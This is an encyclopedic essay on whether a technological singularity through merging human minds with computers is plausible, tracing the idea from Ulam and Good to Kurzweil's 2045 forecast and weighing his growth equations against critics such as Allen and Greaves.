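# A technological singularity through the merger of human minds and computers: whether it is plausible, and when

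## What is meant by the singularity and by merging with machines

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which an intelligence greater than human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee. In most accounts, machines bring it about. Some technologists, most notably the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expect people to join their minds to computers by about 2045 and so take part in it. In this debate, a merger is any union of a human mind with computing hardware, whether by implanting hardware in the skull or by transferring the mind to a computer.

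A singularity and a merger of humans with machines could each happen without the other. Machines that improve themselves could bring about a singularity without any merger, and brain implants could work well without much changing the pace of invention. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from conflating the two ideas, and much of the rest comes from the word "singularity", which has changed its meaning more than once.

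### Where the word comes from

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend and colleague. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. This single sentence in a long memoir is Ulam's summary, not a quotation, and it does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's essay *Can We Survive Technology?* gives some idea of what was on his mind. He wrote that an accelerating industrial revolution had used up the geographical and political room that had until then kept it safe.

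The idea of thinking machines arose separately. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its lasting form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first ultraintelligent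 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

People have no part in Good's explosion after the first step. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave them a reason to want a part in it in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, Moravec complained that a long life loses much of its point if people have to spend it listening to ultraintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He considered genetic engineering as a way to keep up but thought little of it, because a redesigned brain would still consist of protein, and its neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second, would never come near the speed of electronics.

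Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the term popular with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He named four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, the interface between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. Vinge called the use of computer networks and human-computer interfaces for this purpose Intelligence Amplification. He thought it probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure, since an amplified human would keep competitive instincts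 that evolved over millions of years and that a newly built mind might lack.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". His view already differs from the remark in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann.

### Accelerating change, a limit to prediction, and an intelligence explosion

Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature and found that they fall into three main groups (*An overview of models of technological singularity*). Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described the same three groups for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and given each a weak and a strong version.

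Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up because better tools help people develop the next ones sooner. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is an example of this view.

The singularity can also mean a limit on what people can predict, rather than a speed of change. The argument is that predicting what a much smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could always predict its next move could play as well as it does. The strong version of the argument concludes that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable. That seems to go further than the example supports, because a spectator who can't predict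 Deep Blue's next move can still say with some confidence who will win.

An intelligence explosion is Good's loop, in which intelligence improves the source of intelligence. The strong version has a threshold, much like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one initial improvement yields ten in all before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. The strong version therefore depends on whether the true average is above 1, which may differ from one kind of improvement to another. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs new chip factories too, which take longest to build.

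The strong versions of these ideas contradict one another, though the weak versions support one another. Anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, assumes both that the period is predictable and that those machines do not speed up progress. A forecast that the merger will happen in about 2045 relies on smooth curves, and therefore on accelerating change. If human-level AI, meaning a machine that does nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable person, arrives well before then and sets off an intelligence explosion, the smooth curve will fail in the years before 2045, when the forecast relies on it.

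A merger could in principle drive the explosion. Yudkowsky points out that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. But each round of improvement would then depend on living neurons, so Moravec's complaint about their speed would apply. Other versions of the singularity don't involve people in the improvement process. The philosopher Thorstad describes one in which artificial agents learn to improve themselves, become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their makers, and bring about a break in human history.

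### Four routes to a merger

Implants are the most familiar route to merging with machines. A brain-computer interface places electrodes in or near the brain and reads signals from it, writes signals into it, or both. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

Nanorobots are hypothetical machines small enough to travel through the capillaries, the finest blood vessels, and exchange signals with nearby neurons. Kurzweil expects swarms of them to link the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to remote computers without anyone having to open the skull, so that a person could draw on those computers while thinking.

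In gradual replacement, hardware replaces the brain piece by piece while the person stays awake. Moravec introduced a robot surgeon for this purpose in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, and *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes how it operates. The surgeon's microscopic fingers monitor a layer of exposed cells until a computer can reproduce their activity, then remove the cells and connect the tissue underneath to the simulation. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty.

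Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a model of it on a computer so that the model behaves as the original did. Unlike the patient in Moravec's operating room, the model need not be continuous with the original person, and an operator could run many copies of it.

Unlike implants and nanorobots, which add to the biological brain, replacement and uploading do away with it, so they raise questions about personal identity that a better implant does not.

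### Four kinds of growth

Nearly every forecast in this debate extends a curve, and the result depends heavily on which curve is chosen. A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its current size, which means it doubles at a constant interval. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten, a computer scientist and self-described sceptic, gives the example of a bank account at 1% interest, whose balance doubles about every 70 years however large it is. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the doubling times shrink fast enough that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

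The following series all start from 1.

| Step | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 128 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 32,768 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 2.1 billion | 2.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | about 6 × 10⁷⁶ | 5.0 |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | about 7 × 10¹⁵³ | 10 |
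| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | infinite |

The exponential doubles at every step. The double exponential doubles once in the first step, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The hyperbolic series is 10/(10 − t), where t is the step. Its first doubling takes five steps, its second takes two and a half, and its third takes one and a quarter. For most of its course, it looks the least impressive of the four.

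Up to step 4 the logistic and the exponential differ by less than 2%. Sandberg writes the logistic equation as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X′ is the rate of growth, r is a constant and K is the ceiling. While X is tiny compared with K, K − X is nearly constant, so the growth rate is roughly proportional to X and growth is close to exponential. Growth slows noticeably only when X is a sizeable fraction of K, and the curve bends at half the ceiling, here near step 10. With a ceiling of one million, the value at step 4 would be 16.0 instead of 15.8, and the bend would come near step 20. Few historical records are accurate enough to distinguish between those two ceilings at step 4. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore little evidence of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

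Only the hyperbola has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Sandberg shows that if knowledge X grows as X′ = gX^φ, with g a constant, then φ = 1 gives ordinary exponential growth, while any φ above 1, however slightly, sends X to infinity in finite time. Moravec explored cases in between. Growth at a rate of (1 + log X)X is double exponential and stays finite at every date, but growth at a rate of (1 + (log X)²)X becomes infinite in finite time. It is doubtful that anyone could measure research productivity precisely enough to tell which of these formulas holds.

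Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, put numbers on Good's loop in a model that Sandberg also reviews. Money buys machine researchers, and the more researchers there are, the faster computing power per dollar doubles, starting from a doubling time of four years. If spending at first adds the equivalent of the whole original research community every year, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over twenty-one. The timing depends surprisingly little on spending but heavily on the assumption, which the model takes as given, that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

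Felten sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity, but he goes too far in writing that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment under his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the growth rate of the human population had itself risen from 0.001% a year to 1%, in tenfold steps. Sandberg reports that several authors found a good hyperbolic fit to population, though the fit has failed since about 1970. Open Philanthropy finds that the growth rate of output also rose markedly over the past 10,000 years, yet output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since 1900. Faster-than-exponential growth has therefore happened, but it has stopped well short of infinity. Sandberg's view seems sensible that the infinities mark the point at which a model no longer applies and something it left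 out takes over.

### Units of computing power

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). Others count floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A "calculation" has no fixed size, and even a FLOP/s figure needs a stated precision, because a chip can usually process more short numbers per second than long ones. Writers also use such units loosely. Moravec, for example, puts the work of a human brain at ten trillion "computer instructions" per second in *After Life* and at ten trillion "arithmetic operations" in *The Universal Robot*, although many computer instructions only move data and do no arithmetic. Comparisons across these units are accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

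Price-performance is the computing power that a given sum buys, usually per 1,000 dollars. A 4,000-dollar machine that performs 8 trillion calculations per second delivers 2 trillion per 1,000 dollars. If its price halves, the figure rises to 4 trillion, though the machine is no faster. Moravec found a thousandfold gain every twenty years over most of the twentieth century, or one doubling every two years. At that rate, a buyer with a thousand times the budget is twenty years ahead, so he expected supercomputers to match the brain about two decades before personal computers did. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* reports that the doubling time then shortened to 18 months in the 1980s and roughly a year in the 1990s. Growth is faster than exponential for as long as the doubling time keeps shrinking, but three doubling times are too few to show which faster-than-exponential curve the growth follows.

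### The three positions

Kurzweil and those who agree with him think people will merge with computers by about 2045 and share in the runaway growth of intelligence. Sceptics expect no such merger in the foreseeable future, either because the trends behind the forecasts will not continue long enough or because brains are much harder to copy or connect to computers than the forecasts assume. A third camp expects machines to reach a singularity without human beings taking part.

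## The case for a merger by 2045

Kurzweil bases his date on the price of computing. He claims that computing power per dollar has followed one smooth curve since the census machines of 1890. He extends that curve to the middle of the 2040s and compares the capacity machines would have by then with the capacity of human brains. He predicts a merger because he expects people to connect much of that machine capacity to their own minds.

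### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces better methods that the next stage uses, so the pace rises. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money into it, which raises the growth rate itself.

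Any one method, or paradigm, eventually reaches its limits, and Kurzweil expects another to replace it. By his count, computing had gone through five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide. In *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, he named three-dimensional circuits as the sixth.

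His main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which shows speed per 1,000 dollars on a logarithmic scale. The points curve upwards, whereas steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

He makes the looser claim that the rate of progress in technology as a whole doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total is correct only if every decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate grows continuously, the total is about 15,000. The difference hardly matters, since nobody can measure a "year of progress". This part of the law is much harder to test than the part about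 computers.

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil answers the objection that trends stop. He argues that an evolutionary process draws on the order it has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, and he considers both "essentially without limit". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he responds to the objection that nobody can predict inventions. He concedes this for single projects but argues that technology's overall course is predictable, just as physicists can predict the temperature and pressure of a gas without following any one molecule.

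The comparison with a gas is weak because chipmakers don't act independently, whereas a gas is predictable because its molecules are very numerous and move almost independently. Kurzweil himself quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who suspected that Moore's law was largely a set of goals the industry had agreed on. If Isaac was right, the curve is smooth because firms plan for the same target, and an obstacle that stopped one of them could stop them all. The succession of paradigms is better evidence, since the trend survived four complete changes of hardware, but that doesn't guarantee that a replacement will always be ready in time.

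### The equations behind the law

Kurzweil put the argument into mathematical form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

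V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). So knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 per year, both double about every two years.

That would give a straight line on his graph, and he needs one that bends upwards. So he adds the resources that society spends on computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power and resources together:

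dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), which is double-exponential growth because the exponent itself contains an exponential. At any moment the growth rate of W is proportional to resources N, so if resources double in ten years, the doubling time of computing power halves over the same period.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge (V = c₁W). Kurzweil calls this assumption conservative. He points out that better circuit technology, wiring methods and processor designs, and faster algorithms, each multiply a computer's power, whereas the equation only adds their effects.

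But the opposite error is just as possible, because engineers may find the easy improvements first. Suppose that doubling computing power takes four times the knowledge, so that V = c₁√W. With this modest change to the exponent of W, V no longer accelerates when resources are constant, but grows by the same amount every year. If resources grow exponentially, V does too, but in the long run no faster than the resources.

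Kurzweil also considers a model with faster growth, in which innovations fully multiply one another. Knowledge then grows as dW/dt = C^W, with C greater than 1, and reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejects this model because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the historical data fit a double exponential. He prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W, a double-exponential formula that Moravec also explored, in which the logarithm represents the benefit of a growing network. Because he uses the data to choose the equation, the equation can't independently support extrapolating from them.

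The assumption about knowledge, dW/dt = c₂V, also looks odd given the history of computing. For most of the twentieth century people designed computers with little help from computers, and it is hard to see why their knowledge should have grown at a rate proportional to V. The equation would be much better suited to a world in which machines do most of the research.

### The fitted curve

Kurzweil fits the following formula to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

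S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023, (Year − 1900)/100 is 1.23. 20.40/6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4^1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03, so S is about 10¹⁶. Kurzweil estimates the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ cps and that of the human race, rounded up to ten billion people, at 10²⁶. The milestones in the table are his, and the doubling times follow from the slope of the formula.

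| Year | cps per 1,000 dollars | Doubling time at that date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years | |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one human brain for 1,000 dollars |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months | one human brain for one cent |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | all human brains for 1,000 dollars |

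The shrinking doubling time affects the late milestones much more than the early ones. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2026 instead of 2023, and that of the whole human race in about 2066 instead of 2049. A forecast for the 2040s therefore has to assume that the doubling time keeps shrinking, not just that computing grows at a steady exponential rate, as in Moore's law.

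The fitted formula also conflicts with Kurzweil's explanation of the trend. In his model, the growth rate rises in proportion to the resources spent on computing. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so resources should have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. Actual spending went from a few tabulating machines to an industry that the appendix values at about a trillion dollars a year. Either extra money produces far less progress than the model assumes, or something else makes the growth rate rise. This doesn't refute the trend, but it leaves it without the mechanism that was supposed to make it trustworthy.

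### How the curve becomes a date

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and predicts it for 2045. He expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs the calculation from his book.

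According to this argument, 1,000 dollars will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s. The world will by then spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, up from more than 10¹¹ in 2005. That is enough for 10⁹ purchases of 1,000 dollars, so the computers made in one year will total at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, the capacity of all living human brains. By the middle of the 2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ cps, and a year's production will total 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the capacity of the human race.

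Kurzweil doesn't date the singularity to the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts finds no reason in his book why a billionfold expansion should be profound enough when parity is not. Perhaps something disruptive must surely have happened by the time intelligence has expanded a billionfold, but then the disruption could come at any time before 2045.

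The forecast date depends on the multiple of human brain capacity used as the threshold. On the fitted curve, if spending stays at a trillion dollars a year, the computing capacity produced each year reaches that of all human brains in 2026. It passes a thousand times that capacity in 2034, a million times in 2042, a billion times in 2049 and a trillion times in 2055. This rapid growth also makes Kurzweil's forecast robust to a higher figure for the brain's capacity. He estimates that a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would take 10¹⁹ cps per brain, a thousand times the figure he uses, but adopting it would delay the billionfold mark by only about six years.

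The curve doesn't quite give 2045 either. On the curve, a 1,000-dollar computer that year would run at 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, about a fortieth of what the calculation needs, and a year's production of computers would have some 24 million times human capacity. Kurzweil predicts that 1,000 dollars' worth of computing will equal all human brains in the mid-2040s in the main text of the book, in 2049 in its appendix and in 2055 in the Scientific American article. A ten-year spread is respectable for a forecast made decades ahead, but 2045 is a round figure within it, and the arithmetic doesn't support treating it as more exact.

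AI Impacts lists some smaller gaps. The calculation compares the computers made in a single year with all living brains, when it should count all the computers running at the time. AI Impacts thinks one year's production is probably close to that total, because hardware lasts only a few years. Kurzweil also argues that machines will be better than brains with the same capacity because they are more accurate and can always work at their peak, but these advantages don't show that machines would be better overall.

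Software is a more serious problem, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough. In 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and he thought researchers quickly turned new data into working models, so he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compares the speed of this work with that of hardware progress, so he hasn't shown that both will be ready at the same time. He also needs researchers to understand the brain, and their understanding may not grow in proportion to the scanning data.

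### The merger as Kurzweil now describes it

Kurzweil keeps both of his main dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, so that judges who question it by text can't tell it from a person. He treats passing as proof that a machine has mastered language and common sense, and says it would have to hide its superiority in many fields to pass. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of a 2025 interview, he sets a higher bar for human-level AI, which must match experts in every field at once, but gives the same date of 2029.

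The predicted route to human-level AI has changed more than the predicted date. The 2024 book credits recent advances to neural networks with many layers, which learn from examples and became practical once computing was cheap enough. These networks are only loosely based on the brain. The change removes one weakness of the 2005 case, because nobody had to finish a model of the brain first. It also fits his view that cheap hardware matters most.

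Kurzweil expects the merger to follow in the 2030s. He predicts that engineers, with the help of superhuman AI, will build interfaces that link the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to simulated neurons on remote computers. By then, he thinks, the added part of a person's mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 many millions of times. In an earlier talk reported by MIT Sloan, he compared this growth to that of the human neocortex about two million years ago, but said the skull would no longer limit it.

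Kurzweil has long expected nanorobots to make the connection. In the talk from the early 2000s, he rejected "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. Nanorobots would instead connect at billions of places in the brain, and a person with a hundred trillion connections would end up with a million times as many. DevX's *Ray Kurzweil predicts millionfold intelligence increase by 2045* reports that he still envisioned this method when the 2024 book came out. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. He now expects this about a decade later, in the 2030s, but has not changed the 2045 date that depends on it.

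*The Singularity is Nearer* predicts a millions-fold gain in intelligence by 2045, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that merging will multiply our "effective intelligence a billion fold" by the same year. The two figures differ by a factor of up to a thousand, which makes it harder still to see why a billionfold gain in particular should mark the singularity.

Kurzweil also no longer describes the growth of computing as double exponential. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he calls the price-performance of computing since 1939 "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which is ordinary exponential growth. (The two values he quotes there imply a 19-quadrillionfold improvement, not the 75-quadrillionfold one he claims.) The 2024 book also gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than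 the one year he reported in 2001. With ordinary exponential growth, the argument of the 2005 appendix would put the late milestones well after 2049.

Kurzweil held to the forecast in an October 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI". He took the dangers of AI seriously but thought people could control them.

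### Why he expects people to want it

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with computers gradually, not on a single day. He calls the singularity a metaphor and insists that rates of change will stay finite. In his view, it will look like a rupture only to people who have not merged, because those who do will become able to understand the faster change as it happens.

He thinks the process has already started with medicine. Some deaf people use cochlear implants, and some people with Parkinson's disease have electrodes in their brains. In his 2005 account, nanorobots also begin by keeping people healthy and only later expand their intelligence. Each step helps somebody with a specific problem, without anyone having to decide in favour of a merger.

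To argue that everyone else will also choose to merge, he compares the technology to the smartphone. He told Science Friday that hardly anybody in 2005 expected to carry a computer everywhere, and now nobody leaves home without one. He argues that phones are slow because people have to type, so they will prefer answers that appear in their thoughts. In the MIT lecture he described the technology as a phone inside the brain. When asked in the TWiT interview whether people would need implants like those of the company Neuralink, he said that they would not need surgery or even have to wear anything.

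The analogy explains why people might want such a device if it were safe, cheap and easy to remove, but it is little evidence that anyone can build one. A phone reaches the brain through eyes and ears that already work, whereas Kurzweil's interface has to exchange signals with the cortex directly. People can also put a phone away, and they may be more cautious about a device they can't.

His deeper reasons concern what people would gain. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* quotes passages from the 2024 book in which he argues that people who can back up their brains will no longer die from biological failures and will be able to bring their behaviour into line with their values. He writes that death takes away everything that gives life meaning. Someone who shares that view has a strong motive to merge even if the gain in intelligence turns out to be modest.

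Kurzweil allows for people who refuse to merge. In the early 2000s he suggested that they would hardly notice the singularity, because the machines would seem to them like "transcendent servants", meeting all their needs with a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output. He does not expect moral objections to stop the technology either, and compares such debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. His account of the servants assumes that much more powerful minds will go on caring about people who contribute almost nothing to them. One reason he gives is that the new intelligence will derive from human biology and still belong to human civilisation, but powerful people have not always treated others kindly despite their common descent.

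A merged person may also be human in little but origin. After a millionfold expansion, the biological brain would supply about one part in a million of the person's capacity. Kurzweil accepts that the nonbiological part will dominate. In the Scientific American article, he asks what the difference would be between a brain enhanced a millionfold by implants and a machine modelled on a brain and then enhanced. If there is none, the merger differs from a takeover by machines mainly in how it begins.

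### Merging in order to keep up

Kurzweil mostly presents the merger as something people will enjoy. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have made a more defensive case. Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, argues that even a benign AI would leave people behind unless they could connect to it at high speed. He thinks the main bottleneck is output, because people take in pictures quickly but can express themselves only as fast as they talk or type. Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his blog post *The Merge* (2017) that a merger was probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. Like Kurzweil, he thought the merger had already begun with phones. He has since co-founded Merge Labs, which describes its purpose as bridging biological and artificial intelligence. Neuralink's stated mission begins with a more modest goal, restoring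 autonomy to people with unmet medical needs.

Kurzweil agrees with part of this. He wrote in 2005 that unenhanced people would be unable to follow technical progress after the singularity, and in 2001 he remarked that some people wanted to stay unenhanced and still keep their place at the top of the intellectual food chain. But he doesn't expect people and AI to compete, because he expects AI to become an extension of the people who use it.

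The defensive argument gives people a reason to try to merge, but it is not evidence that they will succeed, or do so in time. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and a complete merger in 2045, so for up to sixteen years, people who have not fully merged with machines would live alongside machines at least as capable as they are. If those machines can improve themselves, as he expects, people will need the interface most before they have it. He would answer that the machines will help build the interface, and they might, provided people still direct what the machines work on.

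A faster connection may also fail to solve the problem that Musk describes, because neurons would still be slow, as Moravec complained. By the figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book, a machine completes roughly ten million cycles in the time a neuron takes for one, and more bandwidth would not change that ratio. A better link would let people see more of what an AI was doing and tell it more precisely what they wanted, which could be very useful for controlling it. But for people to keep pace with the AI, the artificial part of the merged mind would have to do nearly all the thinking, and it would have to work at least as well while connected to a slow brain as a rival AI does on its own.

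## The two rival views: no merger in sight, and machines alone

Kurzweil's forecast requires that by about 2045 there be both machines far more capable than people and a way to join them to living brains. Most sceptics deny that such machines are close. The third camp expects the machines but sees no use in joining human brains to them. An argument against one part of the forecast may not apply to the other, and some of the sceptics' arguments have turned out to be stronger against the brain interface than against machine intelligence, their main target.

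### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but expected that people would still be wondering at the end of this century whether it was near. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from the essay and from Kurzweil's response.

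Allen and Greaves argued that a singularity in 2045 would need smarter software as well as faster computers, because a faster computer running today's programs would only produce the same answers sooner. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) summarizes their argument that software with human-level ability could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from a design built from scratch. They expected none of these in time for 2045.

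They thought understanding would come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. In passages that *Existential risk from AI* quotes, they describe brain science as slow laboratory work with unpredictable flashes of insight. New theories sometimes force researchers to reopen questions they thought were settled.

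A brake of this kind could cancel exponential growth. If each step in understanding takes ten times the work of the one before, and research effort grows tenfold every decade, researchers take one step per decade, with no acceleration. But Allen and Greaves give examples of rising difficulty without measuring how fast it rises, so their brake is as much an assumption as Kurzweil's acceleration.

They also doubted that anyone could duplicate a brain without understanding it. They wrote that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, and that hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons together had failed because too little was known about what the neurons do. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, published on Overcoming Bias. He argued that people need to understand a system only to know which details they can safely leave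 out, and that with enough computing power they could leave everything in, just as nobody has to understand a song to play a recording of it. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because engineers know that a microphone captures what the ear would receive, but nobody has shown which measurements of a brain would be equally complete.

That leaves building a mind from scratch, which Allen and Greaves rejected because the AI programs of their day were narrow and brittle. Later progress undercut this objection. From about 2012, neural networks improved rapidly as researchers made them larger and trained them on more data, without first working out how human cognition operates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), called this progress "almost entirely empirical" and added that researchers still couldn't explain why deep learning works. So the complexity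 brake may slow the study of human cognition without delaying human-level AI, because AI researchers have made progress without that understanding.

Engineers who want to merge people with machines can't get around our limited understanding of the brain as easily as those building machines alone, because their device has to exchange meaningful signals with a particular living brain. Machine learning may help here too, since a network can learn to translate signals that nobody understands, but it needs recordings from that brain, which are much harder to collect than text.

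### Kurzweil's reply from the genome

Kurzweil answered within about a week, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), and complained that Allen and Greaves seemed not to have read his book. He defended the law of accelerating returns and repeated an earlier argument about the brain. By his account, Allen had claimed that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil called this impossible because the brain's design comes from the genome, which is far too small to describe so many different circuits.

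The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, and Kurzweil estimates that it compresses to about 50 million. About half of that concerns the brain, which is 25 million bytes or roughly a million lines of code, according to the passage that the biologist PZ Myers attacks in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil instead puts all the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes.

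The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Picking one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of every connection would take some 460 trillion bytes, about eighteen million times what the genome can supply. Kurzweil concludes that the wiring must be highly redundant. He believes the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units with much the same design, so researchers would have to understand that design rather than each unit.

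Myers objects that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, not a design for the brain, which takes shape as cells interact during development. This doesn't quite refute the bound, because the laws of chemistry that govern those cells are the same everywhere and add little information. But using those laws to get from the genome to the brain may take an enormous amount of work.

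The more serious problem is that a short description can be very hard to find or understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but centuries of study have not exhausted the game. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes, so knowing that one of them would suffice barely helps a researcher find it. Kurzweil's answer is effective against the claim that every circuit is unique, but much less so against the complexity brake, which concerns how long understanding takes.

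Later progress in AI supports part of his case. He conceded that learning adds a great deal of information to a brain, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too. The code that defines and trains a large language model is tiny compared with the trained network. A compact design plus a lot of experience can produce wide-ranging abilities, much as he said.

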